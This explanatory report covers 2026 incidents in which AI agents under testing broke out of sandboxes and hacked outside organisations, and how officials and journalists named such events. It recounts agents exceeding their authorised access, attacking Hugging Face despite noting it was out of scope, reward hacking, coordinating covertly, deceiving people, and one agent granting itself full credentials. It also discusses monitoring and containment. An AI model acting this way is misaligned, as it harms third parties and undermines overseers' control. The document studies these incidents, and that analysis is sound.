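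OpenAI's own language changed in stages. On 24 July a spokesperson said the incident "marks an important moment for AI safety", Fortune reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). In August its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", a remark reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It named four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models made loss of control possible.

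"Misalignment" came to be used alongside "security incident" rather than replacing it. OpenAI's technical report still lists its security lessons before its alignment lessons, and CyberScoop summarised the report as concluding that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security. "Security incident" describes what happened to Hugging Face, while "misalignment" explains why the agents did it. In July OpenAI had not yet studied how training had shaped the models, so it could describe the break-in better than it could explain it.

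OpenAI's account still had weaknesses after the break-in was relabelled as misalignment. Its technical report calls the incident "an outlier scenario" produced by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". But the same report says that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common during training, and that agents had been reaching the internet without permission since May. The attack on Hugging Face was an unusually large instance of existing behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed signs.

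Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) still called the break-in a "rogue AI incident" on the day OpenAI called it misalignment.

### Lessons for security and lessons for alignment

The security chapter of OpenAI's technical report treats the agents much like human attackers. It calls the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". It advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, and warns that criminals will build such groups of agents deliberately. It recommends least privilege, strong isolation and several independent defences, so that one failure does not let an attacker through. None of this advice depends on why the agents attacked, so it would be the same if a criminal gang had run them.

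The alignment chapter is about why the agents did this. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the software exactly and received the reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, on a website that had no way to set the time. The agent took full control of the machine and changed the time that way, and OpenAI rewarded this too. OpenAI admits that it is hard to separate bad shortcuts from the clever ones that people often want an agent to find.

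OpenAI trains its models to keep working on hard problems, and during the ExploitGym runs they rarely gave up. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to test the limits of its sandbox and find the message board. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for help. It is also training them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them, such as the one that posted "GO".

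The last alignment lesson applies at least as much to security. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses, and the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Such a reviewer is useful whether the agent is misaligned or compromised by an attacker, because it can stop the action in either case without correcting the cause.

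OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident by studying the behaviour they were supposed to catch, so they may be less effective if the next group of agents behaves differently.

In early July, OpenAI's security team found the compromised service, closed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests. Within a day or so, agents trained in the previous two months got back on the internet through a flaw that nobody had known about. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Alignment training is not dependable enough to replace those controls either. An attack needs only a few agents, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face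 even though some refused.

### Had the agents gone rogue?

*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published on 22 July, reported that two experts disagreed about whether the agent had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the agent had done what it was asked. "It's not gone rogue," he said. "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said "rogue" was the right word for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that a model had developed malicious goals of its own. He added that attacking an outside firm was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the test.

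Neither of them thought the agent was malicious. They disagreed about whether an AI has done what it was asked if it reaches the goal in a way its users obviously would not accept. Safety researchers usually say it has not. Bengio's imagined AI, which kills people to fix climate change, is also pursuing a goal that somebody gave it.

Woodward's answer also fits poorly with the actual instructions. The agents had to exploit a particular program, and one of them wrote that the task was to attack the target, "not external HF". Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, had said much the same as Woodward. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just...*, replied that this blames the instructions rather than the model. It cited a Reuters report that an agent had left notes inside OpenAI's systems about how agents could free themselves from their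 constraints. A few weeks later, OpenAI's description of the message board made that reply look stronger.

The computer scientist Cal Newport agreed with Woodward that nothing had gone rogue, but gave a different reason. A language model only produces text, he explained, so it needs a control program, called a harness, to act. The harness prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, returns the result and repeats. This can continue for days without anybody checking. Newport (2026), in *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?*, pointed out that an ExploitGym system is meant to get around network restrictions and break into servers. The benchmark's creators had already reported that agents often broke in through a different weakness from the one they were given.

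Newport argues in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that the plans go wrong because language models learn to produce plausible text, and a plan can be plausible without being acceptable. A junior engineer would understand that a hacking test is meant to test hacking, and would not steal the answers. Newport compares such a system to a dog with a weed trimmer strapped to it. If the dog jumped the fence and damaged some cars, people would blame whoever attached the trimmer, rather than say the dog had gone rogue.

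Each reading explains some of the facts better than others:

| Fact | Woodward: it did what it was asked | Hobbhahn: it went far beyond what was intended | Newport: software carried out an unpredictable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents were good at hacking and did not refuse | Yes, the test called for it | Not really, since this much was intended | Yes, OpenAI built the system for hacking |
| They attacked a company outside the test | Only if cheating counts as doing the task | Yes | Yes, the plan was plausible but unacceptable |
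| They continued after writing that the attack was out of scope | No | Yes | Partly |
| Attempts to probe off-limits systems increased during training | No | Yes, if training rewarded unintended behaviour | Poorly |

Newport's account of the harness is accurate and useful. It shows that an agent can do a great deal of damage without anything resembling anger or a wish to be free. Newport's account of the model is less convincing. The agents' chains of thought included the point that Newport's junior engineer would have understood, so they had the information, but it did not determine what they did. "Unpredictable" is also a poor description of a group in which more than 90% of the long-standing members did the same thing. OpenAI's training records suggest a more specific cause than a tendency to produce plausible text, namely that OpenAI had repeatedly rewarded models for breaking out of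 bounds.

Hobbhahn's reading fits the later evidence best, although it classifies the behaviour more than it explains it. Unlike Bengio's definition, it does not require a potential for catastrophe. Newport can also be right that OpenAI was negligent, however the agents' later actions are classified, because the company let the tests continue after several alarms.

### Claude, Muse Spark and the British test

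After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic checked its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. On 30 July it reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest was in April. The incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

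Claude had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environments, not because it had broken out. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. So a model that attacked a real company's website had in effect been told that the website was not real. Woodward's description, "it was asked to do something, and it did it", fits these cases much better than the case he was discussing.

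The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem with a supplier of tests rather than as separate failures by the models. That is a fair account of how the models got online, but it doesn't settle whether they should have stopped. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download software. Whether it was misaligned depends on what it had noticed by then, because the wrong instruction only partly explains why a model would continue after seeing signs that it had reached the real internet.

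Anthropic's treatment of the incidents changed much as OpenAI's did. It first presented them as the results of a review of its cybersecurity tests, and later published an "alignment assessment". While preparing transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed some runs with internet access. Those runs included a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for the first search, so 141,006 was the number of runs it had tried to check rather than a reliable total of the relevant runs.

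Meta's case was similar. In early August it confirmed that one of its models had reached the internet during a test and exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta said Irregular had misconfigured the test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and asked about Meta's isolation and monitoring, and about who had approved the reduced safeguards. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. In its first statement, it identified a misconfigured deployment but disclosed little about how the model behaved once it was online.

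On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Its testers had deliberately given the model internet access, again without the model's usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* separates this case from the earlier three because the access was deliberate. Aviatrix, a security company, says the agents created false identities and behaved in potentially harmful ways towards real people. This appears to be the case of the deceived software maintainer that Christiano later described in Toronto.

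A faulty setting does not explain how that model got online, so the evidence for misalignment is clearer than in the Anthropic and Meta cases. But people still chose to connect a model with weakened safeguards to the internet. Least privilege would have meant letting it reach only the sites the test required.

The press often grouped these cases together. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) used "rogue" for OpenAI's models but not for Anthropic's. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* wrote that Anthropic and Meta had both admitted that their systems had "also gone rogue", although neither company's system had needed to escape.

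People in the security industry seem to have confused the incidents too. In an article about Hugging Face, Muncaster (2026) quotes Julie Nicholson of the IT company Advania UK, who said that the agent "chose to deceive people, create false identities, build credibility". That describes the British case well, but at Hugging Face the agents mostly attacked software. When one of them proposed sending a polite email to a dataset's owner, another told it not to.

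## 2023 to October 2026: how government documents name the problem

Governments mostly avoided "rogue" when naming the same mixture of cases. One exception is a guide that cyber security agencies from five countries published in May 2026, in which "rogue agents" means agents that an attacker has compromised. In October, two of those agencies helped define a new kind of incident that excludes compromised agents, and a trade publication called that kind of incident "rogue" too.

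### "Loss of control"

Government documents first called the problem "loss of control". In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The declaration distinguishes deliberate misuse of AI from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is close to misalignment. It does not use the word "rogue".

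The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of scientists chaired by Bengio. The report describes loss of control as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. The second edition, published in February 2026, still treated this as a future possibility because existing systems lacked the necessary abilities.

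That definition is narrower than Bengio's own from 2023. His blog post called an AI that obediently carries out a murderer's orders "potentially rogue", but this definition excludes it because the murderer controls it. The second condition is also hard to meet. OpenAI's agents spent days beyond their limits in July 2026, but OpenAI could still end the test.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, does not use the word "rogue" either. It requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include loss of control of a frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) that causes death or bodily injury. The law does not define loss of control, so in practice whether a case counts depends on whether someone was hurt or killed. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, so it would not qualify under this heading. Another heading, which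 does not require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

By September 2026 people were also using "loss of control" for smaller events. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, applied it to that summer's cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, and offered their essay as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. The term had widened much as "rogue AI" had. Adding "incident" changes the meaning considerably, because an incident ends and somebody writes it up, whereas loss of control in the scientists' sense leaves no clear way to regain it.

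### The AI as victim

US security agencies, by contrast, began by treating AI as something to protect. In 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rehearsed an AI emergency with more than 50 experts at a Microsoft building in Virginia. According to SecurityWeek, the exercise dealt with incidents that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of other systems that it enables or creates, and that disrupt its behaviour badly enough to require intervention. That description covers someone corrupting a bank's fraud-detection model, but it fits poorly when an AI agent that is working smoothly breaks into a stranger's server, because the system in danger is the server.

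CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses "hijacking" for an attacker's takeover of an agent. CAISI was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. The word is a good one because it doesn't suggest that the agent rebelled.

In January 2026 NIST asked the public for advice on securing AI agents. It listed attacks through the data that an agent reads or that developers train it on, and models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody has planted. Separately, it noted that a model nobody has tampered with can still threaten security, for example by exploiting loopholes in its task or pursuing misaligned objectives. In *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from advanced AI, welcomed NIST's plan to write security guidelines for agents.

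In May 2026, NIST's working definition of an AI incident still did not cover an AI acting on its own. Nelson (2026), a computer scientist at NIST, describes AI as either a "victim or target" or a deceiver in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a set of slides from 14 May. The deceiver works either for an attacker (by writing more convincing phishing emails) or for a defender (by running a decoy that lures intruders). Nelson marks the victim's role as the one that meets the working definition NIST shared with CISA.

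### Five risk groups in the May 2026 guidance

On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which it wrote with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The full text, published by the Australian partner, ASD's ACSC, sorts the risks of AI agents into five groups and gives a scenario for each.

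| Risk group | The agencies' scenario | Is there an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An intruder takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's excessive access to change contracts and approve payments. | Yes |
| Design and configuration | A customer-support agent relies on permissions that it checked only at start-up. An intruder who controls one of its components uses them to reach account functions, then moves on to billing and refunds. | Yes |
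| Behaviour | A dishonest insider asks an agent that installs updates to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and it deletes them. | Yes |
| Structure | A flaw in how several agents share work overloads the system. One of them then picks a bad outside tool, which feeds it harmful instructions. | Perhaps, since the tool may be malicious or only misconfigured |
| Accountability | Several agents approve a payment or update a record wrongly, and nobody can work out which of them caused the error. | None mentioned |

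The agencies discuss misalignment in their text on behaviour, under the heading "Goal misalignment and unintended behaviour", but it is not the main cause in any of the scenarios. Even the behaviour scenario is about an agent that does exactly what a person asks. Their example of misalignment is an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which turns off security updates because they require a restart. They also warn that agents may behave differently when they appear to be under evaluation, and may misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down, both of which safety researchers had been writing about for years.

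The agencies cover compromise in several groups of risks. Prompt injection and poisoned training data are in the behaviour group, a few paragraphs below the agent that turns off its updates. Stolen credentials are under privilege. The structure group has a section called "Rogue agents", about how "a single compromised agent" can mislead other agents that trust it. The causes listed there, which include credential theft, tampering with suppliers' software and manipulation of the model, all require an attacker. The agencies probably took the heading from OWASP, whose lists they recommend to readers and whose longer guide uses "rogue agents" for malicious or compromised agents in a group.

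So a security team that follows the May guidance would call a hijacked agent rogue, but not an agent that turns off security updates on its own. Bengio might not have called either one rogue, because the harm is too small.

The agencies also use "compromise" more broadly than most security writing, where it means that an intruder got in. They write that "privilege compromise" occurs when an agent gains more access than its job requires, which can happen through a wrong setting. One of their examples of overly broad permissions is a calendar assistant that can read everybody's meetings, which involves no attack.

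The five groups are much more useful as a checklist of where to look than for naming what went wrong, because one event can belong to four of them. An administrator can check an agent's permissions, settings, behaviour, connections and logs in turn without knowing in advance what will go wrong. When the NSA announced the guidance, its one-line summary of the behaviour group mentioned goal misalignment, specification gaming (exploiting loopholes in a task), deception and unexpected abilities. It left out the attacks that the group also contains, which made the group look more uniform than it is.

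The agencies generally held that AI systems are IT systems, and that organisations should handle AI security within existing frameworks "rather than treating it as a separate or standalone discipline". Kranz had said much the same to Trend Micro. But the agencies also told organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to use them only for low-risk tasks, which is not standard advice for ordinary software.

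### The AI as source: the October 2026 definition

In the summer's incidents the AI did the hacking, so they did not fit a definition in which the AI is the victim. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies whose models had left their test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. Johnson adds that many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened over the summer. A reliable total would require agreement on what to count.

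In mid-October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defined a "super intelligence" (SI) agent as a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and act autonomously towards a specified goal. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new preferred term for AI, and it does not mean what Bengio meant by a superintelligent machine. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database would also meet the definition.

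An "SI control incident" has several elements:

- One or more SI agents take significant actions.
- The actions are "uninstructed", which means that neither the agent's operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take them.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit.
- The operator had imposed those limits to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

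The agent may have been in development, under test or in ordinary use, and the event need not have affected anybody outside the organisation. An event is a "near-miss" if nothing has gone wrong yet but there was a foreseeable or imminent risk that something would.

The title, introduction and definitions do not contain the word "rogue". The definition also doesn't mention the agent's intentions, so a control incident can result from either a faulty memory or a hidden plan. When Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait and began deleting her emails, it took uninstructed actions that defeated a limit she had set to keep control. Whether this counts as a control incident would then depend on whether 200 emails are "significant", and the agencies don't give a threshold. They tell organisations to set their own criteria and leave a common severity score for future work, so two companies'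 totals may not be comparable for some time.

Because the definition includes implicit policies, it covers the PocketOS deletion, which no written rule had literally forbidden. It also covers agents that never had to break out of anything. In tests it reported in August, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times, with live internet access that its staff had provided. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Bhushan says the agents were able to do more than they had authority to do. An implicit policy is supposed to cover that gap. The institute called the actions "unsanctioned", and the phrase "go rogue" came from the headline.

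In a footnote, the agencies say that actions resulting from a prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model count as instructed and are "not treated as the primary cause" of a control incident. The same logic excludes malicious use, since a criminal operator has told the AI what to do. That leaves roughly misalignment and plain error.

A second footnote explains how a control incident relates to the older term "cybersecurity incident", which US law defines as an event that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that breaks security policies. The AI is the source of the trouble in a control incident, while a system or some information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as in July 2026, when the same event was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

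The first of the ten voluntary practices covers technical controls, and its recommendations seem to address the flaws in OpenAI's test environment. The first is least privilege, which means giving agents only the access they need. Operators should also limit communication between agents to intended channels, look for places where agents could leave things for later, and route any internet access through a monitored gateway. They should design their controls expecting agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

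### Three cases

An injected instruction looks like the easiest kind of real event to classify under the definition. For example, a company's assistant might read an invoice containing a hidden instruction and send the payroll file to a stranger. An adversarial source directed the action, so this would be a cybersecurity incident, not a control incident.

The case is harder if the hidden text is only "get the payroll file", and the assistant, lacking access, steals an administrator's password to get it. Under the main text, the test is whether anyone directed the agent "to take the action", which suggests that the theft was uninstructed. Under the footnote, however, all actions "resulting from" an injection count as instructed. The same rule cannot apply to operators, because it would mean that OpenAI instructed its agents to attack Hugging Face when it told them to solve the test. The agencies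 evidently hold an attacker responsible for everything that follows from an injection, but an operator only for what it directed. That division of responsibility is reasonable, but when an attacker is involved, it hides the agent's readiness to steal passwords.

Other agents are even harder to classify. At OpenAI, one agent posted "GO" on the message board, and another took this as permission to continue. The first agent was not the operator, and the agencies don't define "adversarial source". If the term includes the first agent, the second agent's attack was instructed and falls outside the category, which cannot be what anyone intended.

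The definition's second footnote gives "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error" as an example of what a control incident could involve. An event can therefore be a control incident and still be partly a human's fault. Amazon said its December 2025 outage came from "misconfigured access controls—not AI", but under this definition a misconfiguration would not rule out a control incident. Kiro had its engineer's broad permissions, but the classification depends on whether the engineer directed it to delete the environment. If so, there was no control incident. If the engineer had approved something vaguer, there probably was one, whatever the permissions allowed.

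But a misconfiguration alone isn't enough. Trend Micro's salary-leaking chatbot only used the files it had been given. It did not try to get around any restriction, and it is debatable whether repeating a document is a "significant action". A privacy regulator would still care about the leak, and the older definition of a cybersecurity incident clearly covers it.

The agencies also list unauthorised payments as an example of what can happen outside "cyber domains". For instance, a small firm might tell an agent to compare prices for office chairs and ask before buying. The agent finds a sale that ends in ten minutes and orders forty chairs with the firm's saved card. Nobody has hacked the firm and the purchase is genuine, but the firm has had a control incident because the agent broke a limit meant to keep a person in charge.

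Small changes to the story change the answer. If the shop's web page contained hidden text telling agents to order forty chairs, an adversary instructed the purchase and defrauded the firm. If the firm had let the agent spend up to £5,000 without asking, and it spent £4,900 on ugly chairs, the agent chose badly but stayed within its authority. The bank statement would look the same in every version, so an investigator has to read the logs to find out who asked for what before anyone can apply the definition reliably.

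### "Rogue" returns in the headlines

NSA, which co-wrote the guidance, published the first official summary to blur its definition of control incidents. Announcing the guidance in a press release on 20 October, NSA (2026) wrote that control incidents occur when agents take significant actions "outside of the user's intent". This wording omits the definition's condition about attackers. It therefore includes prompt injection, which the footnote excludes, because a user whose assistant obeys a hidden instruction did not intend it to do so. NSA also referred to "real-world impacts", although the definition covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company.

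The same day, SecurityWeek published Townsend's (2026) *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, with a summary that refers to "rogue AI agent incidents". This is a reasonable translation of "SI control incident", because it is shorter, most readers have never heard of SI, and "rogue" fits an agent that does something significant nobody told it to do. But readers already understood the word differently. In May, the NSA and CISA had used "rogue agents" as a heading for compromised agents, and the headline now applied "rogue" to their category for agents that are *not* compromised. A security manager who filed both documents under "rogue" would have merged two problems that the agencies had taken care to separate.

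Johnson's article for CyberScoop, published four days earlier, described agents escaping from test environments without calling them rogue. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026), written for readers who protect industrial equipment, reproduced the definition almost word for word. It included the meaning of "uninstructed" but left out the footnote that mentions prompt injection. So specialists could use the official term, though a newspaper would be unlikely to put it in a headline.

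NIST's own terms are easy to confuse. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting that the agency had held in May with more than 400 participants. There, "SI incidents" include attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The narrower term "SI *control* incident" excludes attackers, so dropping the word "control" makes the category as broad as Trend Micro's.

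In December the word appeared again in an opinion piece for TechRadar, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* (Parnes, 2026). Parnes asks "What about the victims?", and the summary says that NIST's playbook leaves them "dangerously exposed". Ariel Parnes co-founded Mitiga, a company that helps organisations detect and respond to attacks on their cloud systems. Mitiga gains if readers conclude that victims need more help than the government is giving them.

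The complaint still has some force. The October practices are written for whoever runs the agent. They advise operators to set up channels through which outsiders can report an incident, coordinate with affected parties and notify the government. They treat victims as people to be informed, and offer little to a company that finds someone else's agents in its servers, because the agencies define the incident by its source. Under their definition, such a company has had a cybersecurity incident. NIST has published advice on those since the 1990s, and much of it applies whoever the intruder is.

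The older advice does not cover how a victim can find the operator of an agent that nobody sent. Hugging Face learned who was responsible only because OpenAI was investigating at the same time. CISA issued further guidance for defenders in early December. The headline *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) uses the word "intrusions", which describes the events from the victim's side and leaves open whether anyone ordered them.

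## After July 2026: does "going rogue" inform or mislead the public?

After the summer of 2026, many critics wanted journalists to stop writing that AI had "gone rogue". By October, the trade publication Columbia Journalism Review had run an advice column, *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, on how to avoid "hyping the supposed humanity of machines". Other critics said the phrase lets companies blame their software, or makes ordinary faults sound like the start of a catastrophe. The phrase could have any one of these effects without the others, so each criticism needs its own evidence.

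### Does the phrase imply a mind?

James Lewis, writing in August for CEPA, a foreign policy institute, points out that nobody says a Tesla "went rogue" when it fails to recognise a stop sign. He thinks the phrase implies intent, meaning that the machine decided for itself to serve its own interests, and he says this has never happened. In his view, machines only have instructions, and badly written instructions cause errors.

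The Tesla comparison leaves out the most awkward part of the Hugging Face break-in, which is that OpenAI's agents repeatedly wrote that attacking an outside company was beyond their task, then attacked Hugging Face anyway. A car that misses a stop sign has failed to see it. The agents acted more like a car that registers the sign and drives through because somebody is timing the journey. That doesn't require malice, but nobody had written an instruction to attack Hugging Face.

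Newport makes better use of the Tesla example. He lists it with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, as powerful AI systems that nobody expects to go rogue. He argues that the trouble comes from one design, in which a language model writes plans and software carries them out unsupervised. If he is right, the word "AI" in "rogue AI" is more misleading than "rogue", because it makes people suspicious of systems that work quite differently.

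Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objects to language that attributes feelings and desires to AI agents. He said OpenAI's agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". His main target was the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who on 30 August described the agents as three secret "civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. In Patel's account, the agents "became giddy with excitement" and "desperately wanted" things. According to *Rogue AI: Should We Be Worried?* (Furze, 2026), Seth calls this "dangerously misleading" because it distracts people from OpenAI's lax containment, gives them a wrong idea of why the agents acted as they did, and encourages arguments for AI rights.

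Calling the agents "rogue" claims much less than calling them "giddy". The records show that the agents acted outside their task. Their written reasoning and later actions also support the claim that they tried to fool the scorer. That claim is useful because it predicts that they would look for another way if somebody blocked the first. Unlike water running down a slope, they went looking for the examiner's notes. But Seth is right about Patel's version, because excited words in a log cannot show that anything felt excited.

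Such words are hard to avoid altogether. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped with Patel's research, says in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* that describing the incident without them is "extremely hard". Furze, who writes about AI in education, admits to having described models as "searching" and "concluding".

Defenders of the phrase can also say that "rogue" describes conduct, not a mind. Network engineers, for example, call an unapproved router rogue. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, put the point well in July when it wrote that OpenAI's models had instructions to hack but "were not told to leave the building". Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* explains that safety researchers who say "gone rogue" do not mean that an AI has become conscious, but it overcorrects by saying they don't mean that an AI is disregarding human requests either. It also reassures readers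 that such incidents usually stay inside a closed test environment, but the Hugging Face break-in made the news because it didn't.

Furze's own experience shows that whether an AI has "gone rogue" can depend on what "authorised" means. He asked Claude to upload draft posts to his website, forgetting that the computer it was using did not have the password. Claude opened a browser, requested a one-time login link from the website, found the link in Furze's email, which was already open, and logged in as him. It then created a new credential for itself with full permissions. Furze had at some point permitted every step, and he blames himself for not imagining the sequence. He concludes that such systems "aren't going rogue" and are working exactly as designed.

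His conclusion is right about the access, but its claim about design is doubtful. Furze had asked for some drafts to be uploaded, and few people would expect that request to produce a credential with unrestricted access. OpenAI did not design its agents to attack Hugging Face either, although its training had rewarded similar behaviour. "As trained" would be more accurate than "as designed" and would still place responsibility on the company.

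The argument from routers shows only what "rogue" can mean. A reader who has seen the *Terminator* films may well take "AI went rogue" to mean that the AI rebelled, whatever the reporter intended.

### Does it move the blame?

The worry that human-like wording excuses companies predates the summer's incidents. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that people may shift responsibility from developers to the system itself if it seems to have intentions and an identity. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (Brookings, May 2026) applied this to legislation, arguing that the phrase "AI makes a decision" in a policy hides the people who chose the data, set the thresholds and decided to use the result. Brookings recommends verbs such as "classify" and "rank" for software, and would keep "decide" for people and institutions.

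On 7 August, Ahmed (2026), an editor at Fortune, argued in *'Going rogue'* that the phrase is convenient for technology companies, because human responsibility "dissipates" if the public believes that agents act autonomously. Ahmed borrows the term "accountability laundering" from the AI researcher Kate Crawford. But Crawford had used it at a conference in Barcelona months before the break-in, to describe a "shell game" in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user all pass along the question of who is responsible. People and companies can therefore obscure responsibility among themselves without anybody blaming a machine.

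Some critics think the companies encourage the phrase. Newport writes that it is "good business to keep us scared instead of angry". Furze thinks it suits AI companies to present their products as semi-conscious hackers, because then only those companies can save us. Salvaggio (2026), in *The System From Nowhere*, focuses less on motives and criticises any way of talking about an AI system that leaves out its human designers. There is little evidence of a deliberate strategy, since journalists, not OpenAI, supplied the word "rogue" in July.

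OpenAI did adopt "misaligned", and four writers object to that term as well. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's output results from human decisions and reflects no intent of the model's own. In their view, an investigator who starts by asking why the model misbehaved is therefore asking the question the company prefers, one that makes the event look new and mysterious. They would start by asking what managers knew and did. They propose the term "AI model hazards" for conventional safeguard failures for which a company can be held accountable.

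Their timeline shows how this approach can find events that an account limited to the agents' reasoning would miss. It covers 64 days, starting with the first warning signs on 26 May. OpenAI did not shut down the research models until 23 July, three days after confirming that they had attacked Hugging Face. It stopped training and running them on 25 July, and on 29 July it found one copy still active.

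But "conventional failures" is too narrow a description of the cause. An investigator who ignored the models' behaviour would have trouble explaining why OpenAI's repairs in early July kept the agents off the internet for only about a day. "Misaligned" can describe a product defect, as "faulty brakes" does, because OpenAI chose the training that rewarded its models for breaking out of bounds. The word becomes an excuse when a company treats misalignment as something outside its control.

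### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If talk of rogue AI made it hard to blame a company, the effect should appear in the legal response to the year's most famous rogue AI story.

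The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the word, dismissing "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", which makes it sound as if the company ordered the attack.

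Yet the state still uses most of the other language that critics dislike. It alleges that OpenAI's models take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to complete their tasks, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These descriptions strengthen the case against OpenAI, because a company that knows its models deceive their monitors has less excuse for a poorly secured test environment.

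The state also says that the models "do not behave predictably", which seems to conflict with the attack being foreseeable. Both can be true if OpenAI could have foreseen that unreliable agents with hacking skills would harm somebody, without knowing whom. OpenAI had described the break-in in August as a rare and unexpected combination of events, so the argument will probably depend on how specific a warning has to be. No court had decided this by early December.

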